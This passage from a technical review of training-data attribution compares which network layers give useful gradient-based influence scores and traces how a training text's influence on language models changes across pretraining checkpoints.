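$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_z \big\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_z(\theta_c)\big\|}{\sum_c \big\|W_{c+1}-W_c\big\|}$$

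where $c$ runs over checkpoints and $z$ over training texts. The numerator adds up the sizes of all the individual pushes on the weights $W$, and the denominator adds up how far the weights actually moved. The absolute value depends on details such as the batch size, so only comparisons between layers are informative.

To test whether cancellation matters, they removed the texts with the most positive scores for a test example, retrained the model, and measured how much its output for the correct class changed. If the scores are right, it should fall. They then did the same with the most negative scores, after which it should rise. These are the results for a small convolutional classifier of news articles, averaged over different numbers of removed texts:

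| Layer used for the scores | Gradient similarity between texts | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful texts | Change after removing harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

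The later layers clearly did worse here. Their gradients were also more similar across texts, so they provided less information about which texts belong together. The embeddings did about as well as all the layers together. But four layers of one small network are too few to show that cancellation is the cause.

Embedding scores are cheap because a text's gradient is zero for every word that does not occur in it. If $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, the score is

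$$\sum_{w \,\in\, z\,\cap\, q} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_z}{\partial e_w}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_q}{\partial e_w}$$

where the sum covers only words that occur in both texts. This looks like simple word matching, but the error signal makes each gradient depend on how the text uses the word. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that contain "not". The dot product for this word was 0.34 between two pairs in which someone finds a thing unpleasant and does not like it. It was only −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not" as part of "not only".

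Texts with no words in common can still get a score, because BERT, the model used in the main experiments, adds the same start and end tokens to every input. The gradients for these tokens reflect the whole text. For two sentence pairs, one about disliking a person and the other about disliking reading, these tokens alone gave a similarity of 1.15. With an unrelated pair about learning the piano, the similarity was −0.05, even though all three pairs had the same label.

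For BERT classifiers, using the embeddings to find the most helpful texts worked much better than using the last layer. On a task of detecting toxic comments, removing those texts lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100 when they were found with the embeddings and by 0.013 when they were found with the last layer. On news articles, the drops were 0.166 and 0.021. With RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, the drop on toxic comments was only 0.030 with the embeddings and about zero with the last layer. Each had a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the embeddings' advantage there is uncertain.

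Yeh and colleagues also tested the special tokens directly. For each toxic-comment test example, they considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with it. The effect of removing helpful texts shrank to 0.018, but this was still three times the last layer's 0.006. When they left the start token, the end token and other very common words out of the score, the effect disappeared. So common tokens can link texts with different vocabulary, though much more weakly than shared keywords do. This result also depended on the embeddings staying fixed during training. When they could change, removing the texts that any of the methods chose had no effect on predictions.

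It is unclear how well this would work for pretraining data, since Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers. In models like Pythia, tokens attend only to earlier ones, so an end token with nothing after it affects no prediction and has no gradient. The sentences in their experiments also typically shared fewer than five words, while two sequences of 2,048 tokens share far more, most of them uninformative. One version of their method keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text, which would help with this second problem.

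### Which layers find mislabelled texts

Vitel and Chhabra tested the recommendation on larger models and found it mostly did not hold. They used eight sentence-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark and flipped 20% of the training labels. After fine-tuning a model on this data, they scored every training text by its influence on correct predictions for validation texts. They then removed the 30% of texts with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again from the start. If the scores are good, the removed texts should include most of the mislabelled ones, and the new model should be more accurate.

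They repeated this with ten random seeds for each of four models, and compared the word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head that produces the answer. The table gives win rates, meaning how often one group of layers led to higher test accuracy than another on the same task and seed. In each cell, the left number is for TracIn's dot product and the right number is for the cosine similarity between gradients.

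| Layers used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| Top quarter | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
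| Classification head | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.09 |

The classification head was worst or tied for worst in every column, which agrees with what Yeh and colleagues found. The embeddings were the best choice only for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model and the one most like those Yeh and colleagues used. For Mistral 7B, choosing the best layers instead of the worst typically raised accuracy by 10 to 15%.

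Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are usually better than the embeddings. This summarizes the Qwen results reasonably well, but in Mistral the lowest quarter of layers did at least as well as the second quarter, and with cosine similarity the upper half of RoBERTa-Large did best. The Llama results are weak evidence about layers in general, because removing 30% of the texts at random worked as well as the best choice of layers and method.

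Cancellation was a poor guide to which layers work well. The embeddings had the least cancellation in the three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it. But in Llama, the classification head had almost as little (a ratio of 3.1, compared with 2.9 for the embeddings) and still performed worst. Across tasks and seeds, the correlation between a layer group's cancellation and the final accuracy ranged from −0.3 to 0.3.

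They also prove that weights with high cancellation can improve the scores. For example, a mislabelled text might have a gradient of +1 for some weight, and a correctly labelled text −1. These gradients sum to zero, so cancellation is at its maximum. But if a validation text has a gradient of −1, the mislabelled text scores −1 and the correctly labelled one scores +1, which separates them perfectly. High cancellation means that texts push a weight in opposite directions, and this difference may be what one wants to detect.

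### Averages, ranks and votes

A score for a whole dataset has to combine scores from many layers and validation texts. A few extreme values can dominate the usual average. If a training text scores −1,000 with one validation text and +1 with each of 99 others, its average is about −9 and it looks harmful, even though it helps with 99 of the 100 texts.

Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives that use only the order of the scores. Let $r_{q,\ell}(z)$ be the number of training texts that score lower than $z$ for validation text $q$ in layer $\ell$. Then

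$$\mathrm{Rank}(z) = \sum_{q,\ell} r_{q,\ell}(z), \qquad \mathrm{Vote}_k(z) = -\sum_{q,\ell} \max\big(k - r_{q,\ell}(z),\,0\big)$$

With voting, each pair of a validation text and a layer gives $k$ votes against the training text with the lowest score, $k-1$ against the next lowest, and so on, with no votes against texts outside the lowest $k$. Both methods ignore validation texts that the model gets wrong.

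Voting helped TracIn and DataInf (a fast approximation to influence functions) on most tasks, but it made cosine similarity worse on Mistral. In Mistral's lowest quarter of layers, DataInf's win rate against all combinations of method and layers rose from 0.69 to 0.84. TracIn on the classification head rose from twelfth place to a tie for first on Mistral, and from tenth to second on RoBERTa-Large, so the head must contain useful information that averaging had obscured. Much of the apparent difference between layers may come from how researchers combine the scores, and the common advice to avoid the last layer is less well supported than the table suggests.

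Retraining a model for every combination of layers takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra also looked for a measure of quality that takes less. Their Noise Detection Rate is the share of mislabelled texts that fall among the 30% of texts with the lowest scores. Random removal would catch about 30% of the mislabelled texts. With averaged scores, the correlation between this rate and accuracy after retraining was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, it reached 0.8 to 0.9 for DataInf and TracIn on Mistral, but only 0.5 to 0.6 on Llama. The measure requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it can help compare methods in an experiment but can't be computed for ordinary pretraining data.

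If layers learn different things from a text, a single ranking of texts may not be the right goal. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence scores to choose data for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The method gives each text a separate weight in every layer, because a text can matter greatly at one depth and hardly at all at another. Keeping the scores separate when tracing a concept would likewise preserve differences between layers that any total, vote or average removes.

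### Recent arguments for middle layers and for the output matrix

Work from 2026 supports both the middle and the top of the model, but for different purposes. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, looked for layers whose gradients stay the same when only the wording or formatting of a text changes. They made several versions of each validation example and gave every layer the score

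$$S_\ell = \hat{\mu}_\ell - 0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_\ell$$

where $\hat{\mu}_\ell$ is the average size of the layer's gradient (adjusted for Adam) and $\hat{\sigma}_\ell$ is how much it varies between versions of the same example, both standardised across layers. On five benchmarks, the best layer was always between 12 and 16 in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B, and between 18 and 23 in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B.

The chosen layer was then used to select 5% of a collection of instruction-tuning data, and the selections were compared across different wordings of the validation examples. Overlap is the number of texts in both selections divided by the number in either. For LLaMA, the average overlap was 56% with the single layer, compared with 48 to 49% for two methods that use gradients from all layers. For Qwen, it was 47%, compared with 36 to 40%.

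Some of this stability is expected, because Gu and colleagues chose the layer for being stable. Accuracy after fine-tuning is a more independent test, and it improved only slightly. On LLaMA, average accuracy was 47.2% with the single layer, 46.4% with the better of the two all-layer methods, and 45.7% with random selection. The all-layer methods also combined four checkpoints, while the single-layer method used one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer. Averaging the scores of the best three or five layers, instead of using a single layer, changed average accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points.

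Ran and colleagues argue for the output matrix instead. In OLMo-32B, its squared gradient was 27.8 times that of an average layer. If two texts' gradients were equally similar in the output matrix and every layer, the output matrix would contribute as much to a plain dot product as about 28 average layers. This is consistent with the even spread that Grosse and colleagues found, because they left out the output matrix and used an inverse Hessian, which rescales the gradients.

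Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a large gradient is not necessarily useful. They also make the more practical point that the output matrix's gradient can be computed without backpropagation. For one token, this gradient is $r\,h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the last layer's activation and $r$ is the error for each vocabulary token. The model computes both when it makes its prediction.

The weakness of $r$ is that it treats all vocabulary tokens as unrelated. If one text continues with "cat" and another with "kitten", the errors for the two correct tokens are in different entries of $r$ and do not match. Ran and colleagues therefore add a second score that replaces $r$ with $g = W^{\top} r$, where $W$ is the output matrix. The vector $g$ is the error signal for the last layer's activation, and it is similar for two words if their rows in $W$ are similar.

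Ran and colleagues illustrate the difference with Pythia-410M and a query about a cat asleep on a blanket. With $r$, "Feline dozing on coverlet" ranked sixth of seven candidate sentences, behind one about orders for cat food and blankets. With $g$, it ranked fourth, ahead of both sentences that merely shared words with the query. This example is too small to prove much, but they report that $g$ also did consistently better than $r$ on larger tasks that depend on meaning. Scores from the top of the model can therefore reflect more than shared words if one measures error similarity in a space where related words are close together.

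The same work gives a reason to be cautious about the middle layers. Ran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the activations of 1,000 random tokens and found that, in Pythia and OLMo, it varied least in the middle layers and then varied more near the output. If nearly all pairs of tokens are about equally similar, activation similarity does little to distinguish one training text from another, and the ranking depends mostly on error similarity. But small differences between activations can still be informative, and this measurement does not show whether those in the middle layers are.

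### Why the studies disagree

These studies use "influential" for texts with quite different effects. A mislabelled text pushes the model away from correct answers, and a layer can detect it without representing what the text is about. The source of a pretrained concept is a text that helped the model develop a feature, and it may look ordinary.

Vitel and Chhabra's own results suggest that the best layers for one task can be poor ones for another, even in the same model. In an additional experiment, they tested whether training texts have more influence on test texts of the same kind, such as the same type of grammar or maths exercise. Scores from the embedding end of the model were again weak, but the best layers were generally around 20 to 24, in models with 28 and 32 layers. One of these models was Mistral, whose best layers for finding flipped labels were in the lower half.

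The type of output matters too. A classifier makes one decision per text, usually between a few classes, so its last-layer gradients look alike for many unrelated texts and may distinguish too little between them. A language model predicts a word at every position, and its last-layer gradients depend heavily on which words those are, so they may distinguish too much between different wordings. It is therefore risky to apply classifier results about which layer to use to language-model pretraining.

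The studies also differed in which parameters they compared. Grosse and colleagues used MLP weights. Vitel and Chhabra used small trainable matrices added to the attention layers and kept the original weights frozen. They computed gradients for the word embeddings but never updated the embeddings, so the embeddings could not have learned anything from the mislabelled texts. In Yeh and colleagues' main experiments, the embeddings did change during fine-tuning, which may partly explain why embeddings did better there.

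A more direct test would start from a property whose source is known. *Under the Influence* (2026) sets up such a test for pretraining. It divides the corpus into texts that contain a chosen property and a base corpus without it, then checks whether influence functions find the texts with the property. This addresses a problem with all the examples above, which is that a high score may come from another feature that often occurs with the property of interest. Repeating the test one layer at a time would show which layers can be used to trace a concept to its source, rather than which layers produce matches that look abstract to a reader.

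Findings about layer choice might hold only for the checkpoint tested. Grosse and colleagues studied models at the end of pretraining, and the experiments on classifiers and instruction tuning started from fully pretrained models. The middle layers have developed their features by then, so their advantage in linking texts by theme may not extend to early checkpoints.

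## How a training text's influence changes during training

During pretraining, a text can become more helpful for a query, stop mattering, or start to do harm, because activation similarity changes as features form and error similarity changes as the model's mistakes change. Influence scores from one checkpoint are often used to represent all of pretraining, but they may not hold at other steps. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tracked these changes across checkpoints in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Standard influence functions are poorly suited to this because they assume that training has reached a minimum, so the researchers used a different measure.

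### The Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian influence function, or BIF, replaces the single trained model with many slightly different copies of it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted it to individual checkpoints. In their version, the probability of drawing a copy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_c\|^2\Big)$$

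where $\theta_c$ is the checkpoint, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on training text $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that text, normally 1. Copies that predict the training data well are more likely, and so are copies close to the checkpoint. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution favours closeness.

Suppose a training text $z$ now gets slightly more weight. Copies with a high loss on $z$ become less likely. If those copies also tend to have a high loss on the query text $q$, the average loss on $q$ falls. The influence is therefore the negative covariance of the two losses:

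$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,q) = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_q]}{\partial \beta_z} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}_z,\mathcal{L}_q\big)$$

A negative BIF means that $z$ helps with $q$. The covariance itself has the same sign as a TracIn score, positive for helpful texts.

The two measures are closely related. If the copies differ so little that each loss changes linearly between them, the covariance is $g_z^{\top}\Sigma\, g_q$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the copies' parameters. With a very strong pull towards the checkpoint, the copies spread out equally in all directions, and the covariance becomes TracIn's dot product divided by $\gamma$. With a weaker pull, the copies spread less along directions in which the loss curves steeply. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the BIF is then the classical influence function with a damped Hessian. The BIF also includes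 effects of larger parameter changes that gradients at one point don't capture.

A sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on random training data, adds noise, and pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. At each point it reaches, it records the loss on every text of interest. For their Pythia experiments, Lee and colleagues ran four such chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. The method works in the middle of training because it doesn't require the gradient to be zero or the Hessian to be invertible. It can also score a text that the model has not trained on yet, by giving the text a starting weight of zero and predicting the effect of introducing it.

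The main weakness is that the result depends on the sampler's settings. One setting, the strength of the pull, is part of how the copies are defined, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose it. The sampler may also fail to draw copies with the right probabilities. Still, when Kreer and colleagues retrained models on changed data, the BIF predicted the effects about as well as the best classical approximations.

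### Why influence can peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues expected influence to change most when the model moves from one kind of solution to another. Their reasoning comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory divides the space of parameters into regions, called phases, that each contain one kind of solution. With $n$ training examples, the probability of a phase depends on its free energy, which is approximately

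$$F = n\,L + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the phase and $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solution. Lower free energy means higher probability. With little data, a simple phase $U$ can be more probable than a complex phase $V$ that has a lower loss. Phase $V$ takes over once $n(L_U-L_V)$ exceeds $(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\log n$.

Near this switch, some copies are in $U$ and others are in $V$. If the shares are $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, the covariance splits into

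$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{L}_z,\mathcal{L}_q) = \pi_U\,\mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_V + \pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{z,U}-\mu_{z,V})(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V})$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_U$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_V$ are the covariances within each phase, and $\mu_{z,U}$ is the average loss on $z$ in phase $U$. The last part, the between-phase influence, is largest when the copies are evenly divided, and close to zero when nearly all of them are in one phase.

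An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is learning to copy repeated text. The average loss on each of two repetitive texts falls from 4 in phase $U$ to 1 in phase $V$, while the average loss on a third text rises from 2 to 2.5. Within each phase, the losses on any two of the texts have a covariance of 0.1.

| Share of copies that are in phase $V$ | Covariance of the two repetitive texts | Covariance of a repetitive text and the third text |
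|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.35 | −0.28 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The two repetitive texts help each other most in the middle of the transition. A repetitive text slightly helps the third text before and after the transition, but harms it during the transition. The sign of an influence can also change permanently if the covariance within $V$ differs in sign from the covariance within $U$.

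This argument describes an idealised Bayesian learner, but real models train by gradient descent. Lee and colleagues call the link between the two the main gap in their theory. It is also uncertain whether a sampler that stays close to one checkpoint ever reaches a second phase. A peak in measured influence may therefore have a simpler cause, such as a change in the gradients.

### A small network that learns a hierarchy

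Lee and colleagues first tested these predictions on a network simple enough to analyse exactly, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. The network learned which of 15 properties each of eight living things has. It trained on all eight items at every step for 10,000 epochs.

Earlier work by Saxe and colleagues had shown that such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Each distinction $k$ has a strength $s_k$ in the data, which is greater when more items and properties follow it. The strength that the network has learned by time $t$ is

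$$g_k(t) = \frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau}-1+s_k/g_k(0)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. From a small starting value, $g_k$ stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to $s_k$. A distinction that is twice as strong in the data takes roughly half as long to learn.

The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" changes as the network learns broad distinctions and then finer ones. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, giving "dog" more weight in training helps it learn "sparrow" and hurts its learning of "pine". Later, while it is learning to separate mammals from birds, giving "dog" more weight hurts its learning of "sparrow".

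Activation similarity and error similarity explain the reversal. Once the network can tell animals from plants but not mammals from birds, "dog" and "sparrow" have similar activations. Suppose it gives both 0.5 for a mammal property and 0.5 for a bird property. The errors (output minus correct value) are −0.5 and 0.5 for "dog", and 0.5 and −0.5 for "sparrow". Their dot product is −0.5, so a training step that improves one prediction makes the other worse. When the network has learned the distinction, the errors for both words are close to zero, and so is the influence.

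Finer distinctions follow the same pattern. At first, "dog" has about the same influence on "cat" as on a bird, but "cat" is most harmful around epoch 6,000, later than "sparrow". The peaks occur when the network's internal representations of the items separate.

Lee and colleagues checked these results by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the losses on the other items throughout training. The differences in loss rose, fell and changed sign much as the BIF did. The comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because the BIF curves they show use the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results. But an exact derivation for this network and a damped classical influence function gave a similar pattern, so the sign changes are probably not an artefact of the sampler.

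Removing "dog" from the whole run can't show when it mattered. Another experiment removed it for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points, and added up the change in loss over those 100 epochs. For "cat", the removal lowered the loss most around epoch 6,000 and raised it most around epoch 3,000, matching the extremes of the influence curve. This is good evidence that the measure predicts immediate effects, but little evidence that it predicts lasting ones, because the comparison ends when "dog" returns.

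### Repeated sequences and brackets in Pythia

To look for similar changes in a language model, Lee and colleagues computed influence between individual tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They used 600 sequences of 55 tokens and sorted the tokens into six classes, including left delimiters such as "(", right delimiters such as ")", and induction tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the sequence. They averaged the influence between classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens. They used correlations instead of covariances so that a general fall in the size of the losses would not change the scores.

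The influence of induction tokens on one another began to strengthen around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000, and then declined. Lee and colleagues link the start of this rise to the formation of the induction circuit, but step 128 is too early for that. The circuit starts to form near step 390 according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, and later according to other estimates.

The early change more likely occurred because the model was learning common pairs of tokens. A pair that occurs twice in 55 tokens is often common, such as "of the", and a model can predict it from frequencies alone. Pythia learns these frequencies first.

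A follow-up experiment avoided this problem. Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, so only copying could improve its predictions. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences rose sharply just after the scores of the future induction heads began to rise. Influence involving the non-repeated halves hardly changed. Since the sequences had no tokens in common, this is strong evidence that influence can reflect a shared rule soon after the model starts to learn it.

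Left and right delimiters had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon became negative. Perhaps the model at first learned only that punctuation is common, and later had to learn when to open a bracket and when to close one. Later in training, the average influence between left and right delimiters was negative, but left and right brackets of the same type could still influence each other positively, as curly, square and angle brackets did.

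These curves depend somewhat on sampler settings chosen after the results were known. Lee and colleagues plotted results from the settings under which a token's most influential neighbours best predicted its class, and this choice favours clear differences between classes. They report that the overall changes were similar under the other settings, but they tried only two values for each of two sampler parameters.

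### Extra weight on repeated patterns at different times

If influence depends on the state of the model, the same change to the training data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps several times, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. In an unmodified control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

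Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 had little effect on when the heads formed, but their scores stayed high for longer. Extra weight in later windows sped up learning. When the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the induction score rose steeply during the window, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

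The BIF of the control run would have predicted this order. Early in training, the losses on different induction tokens covaried less, and giving one token more weight sometimes raised the loss on others. The covariance became more positive as training went on, most quickly after about step 2,000, and extra weight helped from then on.

This is the most direct evidence that timing matters, because the runs differed only in when the extra weight was applied. But the evidence is from one small model, with one run per window. It is also unclear how much of the early harm is specific to induction. Quadrupling the loss on any large class of tokens might disrupt the first 500 steps, which could be tested by giving random tokens extra weight in the same windows. The early harm may occur because a model without a previous-token head can reduce its loss on induction tokens only by relying more on memorised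 pairs, which would leave less loss for induction heads to reduce.

The result also makes it harder to find the texts from which a model learned to copy. Ranking texts by repetitiveness, or by influence at the last checkpoint, would give similar texts from steps 500 and 5,000 the same rank, even though emphasising such texts at step 500 was harmful in this experiment.

### Adding up scores from different checkpoints

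Because influence can change sign, a total over checkpoints can hide it. Suppose "dog" has TracIn scores of +4 for "sparrow" at one checkpoint and −4 at a later one. The total is zero, the same as for an item that never mattered, although "dog" first helped the network learn about animals and then interfered with its learning about birds. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may correctly estimate the cumulative effect. It is simply the wrong number for someone who wants to know which data drove a particular stage. (The cancellation that Yeh and colleagues measured is a separate problem, in which different texts push the same weights in opposite directions.)

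Scoring each text only at the checkpoint nearest to when it was used in training avoids this problem, but the problem returns when the scores of many texts are added together. If texts with brackets help in the first thousand steps and hurt some queries later, their total over the run could be close to zero.

Comparing checkpoints by rank correlation can hide sign changes too. If every text's score fell by the same amount, many helpful texts could become harmful while the ranking stayed the same. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the signs, sizes and rankings of scores separately.

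### Influence on the finished model

A text that is very helpful at step 1,000 may have little effect on the model at the end of training. Wang and colleagues define this lasting effect by imagining a second run with the same starting parameters and batches, but with the text removed from the one step that used it. The text's trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence is how much the final query loss rises as a result. Their formula for this influence multiplies together one factor for each step after the one that used the text.

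Their formula follows from tracking how far the parameters of the two runs are apart. Under plain gradient descent, removing text $z$ from step $t$ shifts the parameters by $\Delta_{t+1} = \eta_t\, g_z(\theta_t)$. At each later step $k$, both runs train on the same batch, but their gradients differ by about $H_k\Delta_k$, where $H_k$ is that batch's Hessian. The gap therefore changes to

$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\Delta_k$$

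Repeating this until the last step gives the product in their formula.

Later training steps can erase most of a text's influence, which is the gap between the model's parameters when trained with the text and without it. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies this gap by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.001, 37% of the gap remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Along a direction with a tenth of that curvature, 61% remains after 5,000 steps.

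Later training data determines which part of a text's influence disappears. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian by a sum over the texts in the batch, $H_k \approx \sum_{z'} g_{z'}g_{z'}^{\top}$. Under this approximation, each later text shrinks the part of the earlier text's effect on the parameters that lies along the later text's gradient. An early text about quantum computing keeps its influence if few similar texts follow, but loses it if many do, because the model would have learned the same things from them anyway. Losing influence differs from forgetting, since the model can keep the knowledge while no single text remains responsible for it.

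Wang and colleagues applied the method to a Pythia-410M model that they trained from the start on 1% of the usual data. After dividing each batch's average influence by its learning rate, they found three periods:

- For about the first 2,000 steps, influence on the final model was very high.
- It then fell to a low level for a long time.
- Later in training it rose gradually, so that later batches had more influence than earlier ones.

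They attribute the high start to large gradients. These shrink quickly, and under their approximation smaller gradients also mean lower curvature, so later steps erase less of the first batches' influence. After that, gradient sizes change slowly, and two batches differ mainly in how many later steps have reduced their influence, which gives later batches an advantage because fewer steps follow them.

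The scores are divided by the learning rate, so they measure how much effect a batch would have per unit of learning rate. In this run, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps and later declined. The very first batches, and probably the last ones, therefore had less actual influence than the curve suggests.

Real training runs support part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues drew twice as many texts as they needed for each batch and kept those whose gradients best matched a validation batch. Doing this throughout training improved the model. Doing it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of that improvement, while doing it only in the first 2,000 steps gave about half. Careful selection therefore seems to matter little between steps 2,000 and 20,000, when influence is low.

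The timing of a training text can matter more to its influence than an exact match with the query. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the query. After the first pass, the most influential text was a different one, about the history of a war, because the query's own copy had come during the period of low influence. After the second and third passes, the copy was the most influential.

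The step numbers do not transfer to the public Pythia models. Wang and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so their first 2,000 steps covered about 33 million tokens, which Pythia covers in 16 steps. The periods also depend on where training starts. When they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the kind of data used for Pythia, the late rise did not appear.

Evidence that the individual scores are accurate is also limited. Wang and colleagues compared them with actual removals only in small networks that classify handwritten digits. For a convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.82 when they removed an example from one epoch and 0.68 when they removed it from all epochs. The one-epoch test always used the last epoch, so few later steps could add errors. Early pretraining texts are a much harder case because many more steps follow them. Wang and colleagues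 also treat the model as if it had trained with plain gradient descent, although it used AdamW.

### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues avoid choosing a query by measuring how far a text moves the model towards its final parameters. For a whole batch, the contribution is the reduction in squared distance. If $\Delta_t$ is now the parameter change at step $t$,

$$\mathrm{Cont}(B_t) = \|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\|\Delta_t\|^2$$

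The dot product is large when the step points towards the final parameters, and the last term penalizes large steps. The contribution can be divided among texts by writing $\Delta_t$ as the sum of one change per text, which is exact only for plain gradient descent.

Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so Nishida and colleagues approximate each text's contribution from the checkpoints before and after it, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_{c'}$. One can rearrange their formula as

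$$\mathrm{Cont}(x) \approx -2\eta_t\;g_x(\theta_c)\cdot\Big(\theta_T-\frac{\theta_c+\theta_{c'}}{2}\Big)$$

This resembles a TracIn score, but it replaces the query's gradient with the direction between the final parameters and the midpoint of the two checkpoints. Within one interval, a text ranks highly if its training step points towards the final parameters.

The analysis covered 18 training runs: six deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and twelve PolyPythias with 160 or 410 million parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution of 1,000 texts per interval peaked around step 40,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of the texts moved the model away from its final parameters, but by the end of training 8 to 10% did. Most other sizes also had their highest average in the middle of training, but the 160-million-parameter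 model had one high period early and another late.

Part of the late decline follows from the definition, because the distance left to cover and the largest possible contribution both shrink to zero as the model approaches its final parameters. The rising share of texts that point away is also partly expected. When few steps remain, chance differences between batches make up more of the remaining path, and an individual text is less likely to point along it. The peak at step 40,000 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned most from its data at that time.

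This peak can be consistent with the low middle period that Wang and colleagues found, because the two studies measure influence differently. Wang and colleagues' scores measure effects on the final loss and leave out the learning rate, while those of Nishida and colleagues measure movement through parameter space and include it. A step could move the model far in the right direction but have little effect on the final loss, because later data would have moved the model there anyway.

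The approximation is least accurate early in training. Nishida and colleagues retrained three intervals of the 70-million-parameter model, kept every step, and compared exact with approximate contributions. The correlation was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000, and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. Many middle-layer features start to form in the first of these intervals, where the correlation is lowest. Nobody has repeated this check on the larger models.

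Rankings also change if one measures progress towards a different checkpoint. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, moving the endpoint from step 143,000 to step 140,000 left them almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but the correlation fell to 0.57 for step 120,000, −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem because they average over five intervals between steps 10,000 and 131,000. For most of these intervals, steps 30,000 and 70,000 were already past or nearly so, and moving towards them would mean undoing training. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative because four of the five intervals come before step 120,000.

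More fundamentally, the distance between two models' parameters does not measure how differently they behave. Models with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and a small change in parameters can alter an important skill. Matlin and colleagues likewise note that progress towards the final parameters does not prove that a text helped with any particular ability.

### From literature to science

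Nishida and colleagues also found that the kinds of text with the highest and lowest contributions changed during training. They used a classifier to sort texts into 26 subject domains, took 100 texts per domain in each interval, and looked at the 5% with the highest contributions and the 5% with the lowest.

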